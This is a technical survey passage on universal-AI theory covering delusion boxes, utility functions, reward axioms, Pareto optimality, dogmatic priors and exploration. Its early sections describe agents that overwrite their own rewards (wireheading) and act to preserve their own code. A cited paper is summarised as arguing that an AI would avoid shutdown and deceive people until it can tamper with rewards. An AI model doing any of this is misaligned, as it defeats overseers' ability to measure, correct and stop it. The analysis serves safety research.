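Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own percepts. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box". Each action consists of a command for the inner environment and a program d for the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that always returns a reward of 1.

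Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in the utility they assign after each step and in how they weight future steps. In the table, ρ(h) is the prior weight of all programs consistent with the history h.

| Agent | Utility after history h | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward | the next m, equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations reach the goal, otherwise 0 | all, with weights that halve at each step | yes |
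| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m, equally | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the one m steps ahead | not consistently |

Let P be the probability the reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that every environment without a box gives the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). A robot that sits in room B with the 80% sensor has r̄ = 0.8, so it switches to the box by the time P passes 0.83. The box only has to overwrite the reward and can let all other information through.

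The goal-seeking agent has to overwrite its observations, because its goal is a function of them. Suppose 3 observations are enough to satisfy the goal, but producing them without the box takes 10 actions. The box saves 7 steps, each of which would halve the utility, so the agent uses it when P exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.008.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to return something predictable. It can conclude that a box exists long before it understands the world behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes at most about log₂(1/w) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight w. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, the agent needs at most about 3 errors to conclude that a box exists. Learning the true environment may take 100 errors if its weight is 2^(−100).

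A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a percept it has programmed itself, because that percept rules out no environment containing a delusion box. Real percepts can keep ruling out environments until few besides the true one remain. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows the true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking is too specialised a goal to help designers who want an agent to do something else.

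Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with arguments, not as theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as large as needed. A Bayes-optimal agent may not explore that much, as in the example of the robot that never tries the doorway, so an AIXI with an unfavourable prior might never find the box. The moving window of m steps also makes the reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents time-inconsistent, though Ring and Orseau say their discussion also holds for more general weights.

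The delusion box satisfies all of the interface's assumptions. The program d is part of the action and the percept comes afterwards, so the box and the inner environment together form an ordinary ν. All the earlier theorems apply to it, and they imply that a reward-maximising agent should use the box. The designer's assumption that the reward measures the task is false here. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this failure, called wireheading, from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. A better reward function can help with those other kinds but not with wireheading, because the agent can overwrite the better reward too.

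Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program as well, which does violate the interface. The reward-seeking agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program stays intact. If the only alternative program sets the box to return 0, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one that only aims to preserve its own code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that a future AI system that might later be able to tamper with its rewards has reasons to avoid being switched off and to deceive people until then.

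### Can a utility over histories avoid the box?

The goal-seeking agent already has a utility over histories, so changing the form of the goal isn't enough. Its utility depends only on observations, and the box can produce any observations. Histories also contain actions, so if the designer knows which part of the action programs the box, the designer can set u to 0 for every history in which the agent changes that program. The agent will then leave the program alone.

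This is harder if the robot can deceive itself with ordinary movements, such as holding a photograph of room B in front of its camera. We can model this with a third action, "cover", which leaves the robot where it is and guarantees a reading of B. Over two steps, a reward-maximising robot covers its camera twice and gets a total reward of 2, while the best honest policy gets 1.48.

Now let the utility at each step be the probability, given the history so far, that the robot is really in B. Covering the camera in room A is then worth nothing, so the robot moves first. Suppose it has three steps in all and reads A after the move, when the probability that it is in B is 0.69. If it stays and looks again, it can correct itself at the last step, where its expected utility is 0.79. That is higher than the 0.69 it expects if it covers the camera and learns nothing, so it leaves the camera uncovered.

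This utility is a function of actions and percepts, so a utility over histories can avoid the box. But the designer needed a model of the flat to write this utility down. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent has to learn the model instead. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a utility has to depend on the entire history, because the learned model does.

In Hibbard's own example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that normally cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance at each step that the cycle breaks. The agent can see two of them, or overwrite what it sees, and earns utility when its action matches the third. The third variable always equals the previous value of one of the visible two, so an agent that leaves its observations alone can match it every time. An agent that overwrites them has to assume that the cycle is unbroken. Hibbard proves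 that the agent never overwrites its observations once it has the right model, and argues that it is very likely to learn that model during a training period.

Hibbard acknowledges that two worked examples do not prove anything about agents in general. The argument also relies on observations being useful later. Accurate observations have no extra value in a deterministic environment that the agent already understands, or at the robot's last step, where "stay" and "cover" have equal utility.

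A utility function on hidden states can also be wrong. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues, in reply to Hibbard, that some such functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. An obvious example is a function that values the state of the camera image instead of the state of the room. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of Hibbard's approach, concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

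### Two programs, one environment

Model-based utility has a further difficulty, even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose the robot controls the switch for a cellar lamp that it never sees, and its task is to keep the lamp lit. Two programs are identical except that the lamp is on when the switch is up in the first, and on when the switch is down in the second. They give the same probability to every string of percepts for every string of actions, so they define the same ν(e‖a). Yet keeping the switch up has utility 1 in the first program and 0 in the second.

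The utility is therefore no longer a function of the environment as the theory defines it. This cannot happen when rewards are part of the percept, because V_ν^π depends only on ν and π.

More data does not help, because each percept multiplies the weights of both programs by the same factor. If the first program is one bit shorter, it will always have twice the weight of the second. Hibbard's rule then selects the first program and treats the lamp as certainly on, while averaging over the two gives a probability of ⅔ that it is on. In another programming language the second program might be shorter, and the robot would do the opposite. Such differences in prior weight matter less for prediction as data accumulates, but here they permanently determine the robot's behaviour.

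The convergence theorem still applies to Hibbard's u(h), because u(h) is a function of the history. But it only guarantees that the robot correctly predicts its own later estimates of whether the lamp is on, and the lamp may be off all along.

A model may also have no internal states. If the robot's model of the flat is just a table of probabilities for every history, the term "the robot's room" in a utility function has nothing to refer to. Hibbard recognises a version of this problem. The designer writes a specification, such as a person's name and photograph, and the agent looks for a matching structure in its model, but it may find none or several. He treats the specification as a prior assumption about the world, which designers can reasonably make for agents in the physical world but not for arbitrary environments.

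That seems a fair answer for practical systems, but it loses some of the generality AIXI was meant to have. Hibbard replies that using rewards also requires strong assumptions, since a signal that accurately indicates what the agent should do is already substantial knowledge about the environment.

### When preferences reduce to a sum of rewards

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals this is true of. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

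- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C in the same proportion does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when it is equivalent to maximising the expectation of some utility u over histories. Any such utility can be converted into rewards. Let x be one step, meaning an action and a percept, and define the reward for x after history h as u(hx) − u(h). The rewards along any history then add up to its utility minus the utility of the empty history, which is constant. Computing these rewards requires remembering the whole history.

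A Markov reward depends only on the current step, and this requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write x·A for the distribution in which step x comes first and A follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) · (u(A) − u(B))

Putting the same step in front of two alternatives may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. Now give the empty history utility 0, let B be the empty history, and call the utility of the single step r(x). The axiom becomes

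u(x·A) = r(x) + γ(x) · u(A)

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, subtracting this equation for B from the one for A gives back the axiom. The five axioms are therefore necessary and sufficient, and the theorem has a formal version in the proof assistant Lean.

The goal of seeing both rooms in two readings violates the fifth axiom. The better second reading is B if the first was A, and A if the first was B. A nonnegative factor γ(x) cannot produce this reversal of preference.

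Even AIXI's goal can violate the equation. With power discounting, where the reward at step k has weight 1/k², adding a step at the start multiplies the first reward's weight by 1/4 and the second's by 4/9, so no single factor fits both. But if the percept includes a clock, γ(x) can depend on the time, and the same goal satisfies the equation.

Other goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose an agent wants as much reward as possible while using at most 1 unit of energy on average. It prefers a plan that yields a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit to a plan that yields a reward of 3 but uses 2 units, which is over the limit. If a coin toss decides whether either plan goes ahead, the second yields an average reward of 1.5 and uses 1 unit on average, so the agent now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Lexicographic goals, in which a second objective only breaks ties in the first,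 violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate axiomatic framework for them.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who sends rewards to a separate agent and may observe more than the agent does. The axioms then apply to the designer's observations. The theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but not that they reach the agent unaltered. The delusion box is a problem because it can alter the rewards before the agent receives them.

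### What Markov rewards cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in a finite MDP as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. It shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

The simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both actions are optimal in each state. By the Bellman equation, the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal, so no reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. For the same reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state is only the position.

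Another counterexample is a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this out from the start, because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce. The two-state task violates their fifth axiom.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small MDPs, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some sets could not be expressed. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and finds one if it does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues point out that this greater expressiveness requires giving up at least one axiom.

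Adding memory to the state is often enough to handle rewards that depend on history. A reward machine is a finite-state device that records the relevant past. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a market earns a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine has to record which it collected. Ordinary reward machines return fixed numbers, and the paper generalises them to noisy rewards. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for a related device that an optimal Markov policy on the combined states of device and environment is also optimal for the original history-dependent goal. In Hutter's setting the agent already has the whole history, so it needs no such device.

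*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps the dependence on history and requires only a recursive form like the Bellman equation. One of its axioms requires the decision maker to agree with their future self once the next state is known. How present and future combine may then also depend on the history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that expressiveness is only one question about rewards, and that much of the history of their use has to do with how convenient they are for computation.

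Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward in advance.

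## Pareto optimality, Bayes optimality and the choice of prior

An agent that does not know its environment cannot count on achieving the highest value in every environment it might face, even with a well-chosen reward. In an example of Hutter's, two candidate environments differ only in which first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and which leads to a reward of 0 forever, so every deterministic policy receives no reward in one of them. A criterion for good policies therefore has to compare performance across a class of environments.

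### Pareto optimality

A policy π̃ dominates a policy π in a class of environments if V_ν^π̃ ≥ V_ν^π for every ν in the class, with strict inequality for at least one. (A value written without a history is the value at the start.) A policy is Pareto optimal in the class if no policy dominates it.

The robot with a perfect sensor may have had its two buttons swapped. Over two steps, pressing "stay" twice has value 0 with normal wiring and 1.08 with swapped wiring. Pressing "stay" and then "move" has value 0.9 with normal wiring and 1.8 with swapped wiring. The second policy dominates the first because its value is higher with either wiring, so pressing "stay" twice is not Pareto optimal in this class of two environments.

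Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in the class that its mixture averages over. Let π_ξ be a policy that maximises value under the mixture ξ, and suppose that some π̃ dominates it. Because value is linear in the environment,

V_ξ^π̃ = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π̃ > Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^{π_ξ} = V_ξ^∗

The inequality is strict because every weight is positive and π̃ is better in at least one environment and worse in none. But no policy can have a higher value under ξ than V_ξ^∗, so π̃ cannot exist.

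The proof compares the two sums term by term, so it requires the same environments and weights for both policies. Suppose policy A has values 0.8 and 0.2 in two worlds and policy B has 0.9 and 0.3, so B dominates A. If the agent treats its own policy as evidence about which world it is in, it might give the first world weight 0.9 when it considers A and only 0.1 when it considers B. The weighted averages are then 0.74 for A and 0.36 for B, so the agent picks A, the dominated policy.

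Even when a world reads the agent's program, the proof still holds if every candidate world fixes a value for every policy, the weights stay the same, and the agent chooses its whole policy at the start. It may not hold for an agent that relies on the Bellman equation.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but also wanted stronger conditions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that every deterministic policy is Pareto optimal when the environment class contains all computable environments. Leike extends the result to stochastic policies.

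Let π be any policy, and suppose that π̃ dominates it. The two policies have different values in some environment. At some history that both can produce, they must therefore give different probabilities to the next action, at a time when later rewards still carry weight. Let h be a shortest such history, with k − 1 steps. Since the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, there is an action α that π takes after h with a higher probability than π̃ does. Now define an environment μ as follows:

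- During the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the percepts in h, whatever the agent does.
- From step k onwards, μ returns a reward of 1 forever if the agent's first k actions were those in h followed by α. Otherwise it returns a reward of 0 forever.

The early rewards are the same for both policies. Given the percepts in h, both also take the actions in h with the same probability p > 0, because h is the first place where they differ. Hence

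V_μ^π − V_μ^π̃ = p · (π(α | h) − π̃(α | h)) · Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0

So π̃ does worse than π in μ and does not dominate it after all. (Leike's printed environment checks only the action at step k. That is enough for deterministic policies, but a random policy can reach step k by other actions, so μ has to check those too.)

The environment μ is computable even if π is not. A program for μ stores a finite list of k − 1 percepts and k actions, and it never runs π. There may be no method for finding the right list, but the proof only requires that the program exist. Since μ needs only finitely many hidden states, the result also holds for the class of all finite-state POMDPs.

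For the robot, one can add an environment that first returns the reading A and then returns B only if both presses were "stay". Pressing "stay" and then "move" earns nothing there, so it no longer dominates pressing "stay" twice. But another policy still does: it presses "stay" first, then "stay" again after A or "move" after B. Its values in the three environments are 0, 1.89 and 1, compared with 0, 1.08 and 1 for pressing "stay" twice. Stopping this policy from dominating requires a further environment, which starts with the reading B. The class of all computable environments contains such an environment for every policy that might otherwise dominate.

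Hutter's theorem is therefore correct but doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, since even a policy that ignores its percepts is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality still rules out some policies in small classes of environments, such as the two wirings.

### Balanced Pareto optimality and Legg–Hutter intelligence

Hutter also proved a stronger property. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal for the weights w_ν if, for every policy π̃,

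Σ_ν w_ν · (V_ν^π − V_ν^π̃) ≥ 0

A rival may now do better in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. If it loses Δ in a single environment λ, it can gain at most Δ · w_λ/w_η in another environment η. With weights of 2^(−K), a loss of 0.5 in a 20-bit environment allows a gain of at most 0.0005 in a 10-bit one. If the loss is in the 10-bit environment instead, the bound on the gain in the 20-bit one is 512, which is no restriction because values never exceed 1.

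A proposal for measuring intelligence leads to the same condition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define the score

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν^π

over all computable environments. They use no discounting, and instead require that the total reward in each environment never exceed 1. They weight environments by the complexity of their description and not by their difficulty, since a very complex environment that always pays the maximum reward is easy. Leike generalises the score to any mixture ξ and to discounted values, and writes it Υ_ξ.

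By linearity, Υ_ξ(π) equals V_ξ^π, and the sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality equals V_ξ^π − V_ξ^π̃. A policy is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises value under ξ, which is the same as having the highest intelligence score. Leike's definition of Bayes optimality differs only in also requiring the best action after histories that the policy never produces.

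This makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition, provided that the score uses AIXI's own prior. The policy that minimises expected reward under that prior has the lowest score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. Computable policies can get arbitrarily close to the highest and lowest scores by using a table of what AIXI or the minimising policy would do in the first k steps. If k is large enough, discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

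### The dogmatic prior

The weights 2^(−K) depend on which universal machine runs the programs, but this matters little for prediction. Meulemans and colleagues restate the invariance theorem, by which switching machines changes K by at most a constant. The bound on the number of errors that Solomonoff's universal predictor makes on a computable sequence depends on K, so it also changes only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

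Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no such invariance theorem. Take any computable deterministic policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any small ε > 0. Let ν be the environment that gives the same percepts as ξ while the agent acts as π would, and gives a reward of 0 forever from the first deviation. Because π is computable, ν can be approximated from below, so it belongs to AIXI's class. The dogmatic prior gives it most of the weight:

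ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is also a universal mixture, because it gives every environment in the class positive weight. While the agent follows π, both parts assign the same probability to every percept, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) of the total.

After a history h in which the agent has followed π, it expects V_ξ^π(h) if it continues with π, because ν and ξ both give this value. If it deviates, ν contributes nothing to the expected value and ξ contributes at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The action of π is therefore the only optimal one whenever V_ξ^π(h) > ε. With ε = 0.01, a robot whose policy π is to stay in room A will remain there as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from staying. The earlier example of the robot and the hole in the doorway is a small case of this.

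By choosing ε small enough, one can make AIXI copy π for any desired number of steps. Discounting takes care of the rest, so AIXI's value comes as close as one likes to that of π in every environment, computable or not. Three corollaries follow:

- If π is a computable policy with nearly the lowest score under ξ, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also scores near the minimum under ξ.
- For any AIXI, some universal prior gives it a score of at most ε and gives other policies at least 1 − ε. That prior puts weight 1 − ε on an environment that pays 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other.
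- Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under a suitable universal prior.

The failures occur in simple tasks too. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm whose expected reward is not zero. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI earns ⅓ per step, less than the ½ it would earn by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that looks only one step ahead succeeds at prediction. Once it knows the sequence, it expects almost no reward from following π at a step where π errs, so the threatened punishment for deviating is hardly worse.

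### The indifference prior

A second construction removes the connection between actions and percepts. Suppose that the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine U′ from an ordinary one, U. It reads the first m bits of each program as a mask s, and runs the rest of the program on U with the masked actions:

U′(s p, a) = U(p, a xor s)

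Here "xor" flips the action at each step where the mask has a 1. All masks have the same length and so the same weight. Whatever actions the agent takes, the masked actions run through every possible string exactly once, and the mixture becomes an average over all of them:

ξ′(e‖a) = 2^(−m) · Σ_b ξ(e‖b)

where b runs over all strings of m actions. Since a has disappeared from the right-hand side, no action affects any reward, and every policy is optimal. What AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

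For the robot with the faulty sensor, the probability of reading B twice normally ranges from 0.04 after "stay, stay" to 0.58 after "move, stay". With a random mask, the probability is 0.2425, the average over all four pairs of actions, whichever buttons the robot presses. Choosing the second button based on the first reading does not change this, because the second bit of the mask is independent of the first.

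This machine is more contrived than the dogmatic one because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be built for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions matter.

Leike adds a third machine, aimed at AIXItl, a resource-limited version of AIXI that runs a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overstates its own value. Alongside each program, the machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds one, and the machine computes the same results as an ordinary machine. But proving that a program on this machine never overstates its value would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl has no programs to run.

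### Defending a universal prior

Hutter wrote in 2003, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". One of his arguments is that AIXI may count as optimal by construction. In a bandit problem with unknown success probabilities, the traditional Bayesian solution puts a uniform prior on those probabilities and maximises expected reward. Many people call this solution optimal although it depends on the prior. Hutter sees AIXI's weights 2^(−K) as the counterpart of the uniform prior and justifies them by Occam's razor.

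*Universal Intelligence* supports the principle with a question from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, but it also fits a fourth-degree polynomial whose next value is 58, and nearly everyone answers 10. Another of its examples resembles the dogmatic prior. A questioner offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and gives you each note if you say "Yes". Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say "Yes" to the thirteenth. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, because you have seen no evidence of the threat. On this view, an agent with a dogmatic prior believes in such threats without evidence.

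The dogmatic prior also prefers short programs, but it measures their length on a machine where the program for the gun is short. Occam's razor does not determine which machine to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of testing agents in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

One could require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter calculate that simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, π and ε, which is a small number for a policy such as "always stay". The requirement therefore excludes dogmas about complicated policies but not about simple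 ones, and someone still has to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010 by looking for a stationary distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

A more practical defence is to choose a simple machine and test agents on it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that no universal machine is canonical and that bad choices can cause serious problems. They build a test from random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for random numbers. One bit of each program determines whether the sign of the rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. They expect the choice of machine to matter for ordinary learning algorithms, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless.

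They also expect AIXI to score well on any machine if it can train on sample environments first. That seems too optimistic, because a dogmatic AIXI would also follow π during training and learn nothing about the alternatives. Histories in which another agent deviated from π and still received high reward would refute this dogma, but they would not refute a prior under which the punishment begins only after training.

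Hutter's defence shows that AIXI acts well by the standard of its own prior, but not that the prior is a good one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. An optimality criterion that does not depend on the prior has to require something else, such as learning to act optimally in the long run.

### The measure in recent work

The intelligence measure remains in use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum. They call an AI human-level if it roughly matches a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. AIXI is the upper end of the scale by definition. They stress that they do not use the score literally, and they compute no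 scores. The continuum mainly lets them discuss progress beyond the human level without fixing exact thresholds.

They state AIXI's optimality relative to the universal prior, as the highest expected reward under that prior. But they also call the prior "not an arbitrary choice", and claim that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake more specialised algorithms as the set of tasks becomes broad enough. By the corollaries above, this guarantee holds only for scores that use AIXI's own prior. Under a different universal prior, AIXI can score near the bottom of the continuum on the same broad set of tasks.

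Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They consider limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. They also grant that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Such data helps against a dogmatic prior only if it shows the results of actions the agent would not have taken itself.

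## Asymptotic optimality and exploration

Asymptotic optimality asks an agent to act as well as possible eventually, whatever the true environment is. For a policy π in the true environment μ, let

Δₜ = V_μ^∗(hₜ) − V_μ^π(hₜ)

be the value that π gives up after history hₜ by not acting optimally from then on. The policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. The kinds of asymptotic optimality differ in what "tends to zero" means:

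| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | Δₜ → 0 with probability one |
| Weak | (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability one |
| In mean | E[Δₜ] → 0 |

Lattimore and Hutter defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Leike shows that strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two kinds, neither of which implies the other.

The probabilities are those of μ^π, so both values in Δₜ start from a history that π itself produced. A robot that has walked into the hole in the doorway therefore counts as optimal, because the best policy does just as badly from there, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out.

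Suppose a reward of 1 is available at every step, the weights are 0.9ᵗ, and a deterministic robot misses the reward at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its gap is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it is weakly but not strongly optimal. A second robot misses the reward at step t with probability 1/t. With probability one it also misses infinitely many rewards, but its gap at step t is at most 1/t because a policy's value averages over its future random choices. The second robot is therefore strongly optimal in this environment. The same averaging gives random policies their advantage in what follows.

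### Why deterministic policies fail

An agent must keep exploring indefinitely, because the environment may change after its last test. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

An example uses discount weights 0.9ᵗ and an environment where "up" always gives reward ½ and "down" gives 0. At the start of three "downs" in a row, the agent's value is at most ½ × 0.9³, or about 0.36, which is 0.14 below the optimum. A strongly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often, so there is a step T after which it never does so again. A second environment is identical until step T, but from then on the third "down" in a row gives reward 1, and so does every later "down". An agent following the policy receives the same percepts in both environments and never discovers the difference.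 Its value in the second environment is at most ½, while always playing "down" from now on has value 0.9² = 0.81. For any computable discount function, the same construction gives a gap of at least ¼ forever.

No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy and give reward 1 only for the action the policy would not take, so the gap is 1 at every step. This environment still satisfies policy independence, since it rewards every agent by the same rule. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable stochastic policy could be weakly optimal, and think it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules this out if the policy's action probabilities are computable. With two actions, the environment estimates these probabilities to within 0.01 and gives reward 1 for the action with the lower estimate. The policy then gets an average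 reward of at most 0.51 per step, out of a possible 1.

Leike states that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal over all computable environments if the horizon does not grow more slowly than the agent's age t. For example, discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)) make the horizon grow in proportion to age. Suppose "up" pays ½ and "down" pays ¼, but "down" pays 1 once the agent has played it continuously from some step t to step 2t. If "down" never pays 1, each test of this length lowers the agent's average value up to step 2t by at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop testing at some point. If an environment introduces the reward only after that point, the policy remains at least ⅛ below the optimum.

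With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent for deterministic environments that goes through a list of environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. If the optimal actions for the environment the agent settles on kept being suboptimal in the true environment, some burst would by chance consist of the truly optimal actions and produce a percept that refutes the agent's chosen environment.

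### Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and Leike gives the following version of the proof.

In the environment μ, pressing button β always gives reward ½. Pressing button α at step t starts a stretch without reward, so long that only a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent presses α infinitely often. Its true value at those steps is at most 1/t, so by on-policy value convergence its own estimate of that value must also tend to zero. But μ is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w_μ. Since always pressing β has value ½ in μ, the agent's estimate is always at least w_μ/2. This contradicts the supposition, so the agent presses α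 only finitely often.

The agent therefore stops pressing α at some step t₀. Another environment is identical to μ until t₀, after which α gives reward 1 every time. In this environment the agent sees the same percepts as in μ, so it keeps pressing β and stays exactly ½ below the optimum forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The result holds for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight, not only for dogmatic priors, which can stop exploration from the first step.

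### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which a Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ does learn to act optimally. Let μ be the true environment, with positive weight in the mixture, and let π be any policy. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, … such that, for every environment ν in the class,

V_ν^∗(hₜ) − V_ν^{πₜ}(hₜ) → 0 with probability one under μ^π

Then

V_μ^∗(hₜ) − V_μ^{π_ξ}(hₜ) → 0 with probability one under μ^π

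The policy π produces the history in both lines. Each πₜ, like π_ξ, only has to do well if it takes over at step t. So if π is a thorough explorer, the theorem implies only that a Bayes-optimal agent would act optimally after inheriting the explorer's history. It is easy to misread the theorem as implying that if some policy learns to act optimally on its own history, then so does the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book is not very explicit about where the histories come from.

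Showing that the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds by itself requires setting π = π_ξ and checking the condition on histories that may contain very little exploration. Hutter noted in his original paper that these histories are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for all action histories. Orseau's result implies that the condition cannot hold for π = π_ξ in the class of all computable environments.

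The proof is short. Leaving out the argument hₜ of the values,

w(μ | hₜ) · (V_μ^∗ − V_μ^{π_ξ}) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | hₜ) · (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^{π_ξ}) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | hₜ) · (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^{πₜ})

The first step adds nonnegative terms. The second holds because π_ξ has the highest average value under the current weights. The last sum tends to zero by assumption, and the weight of μ stays above a positive constant.

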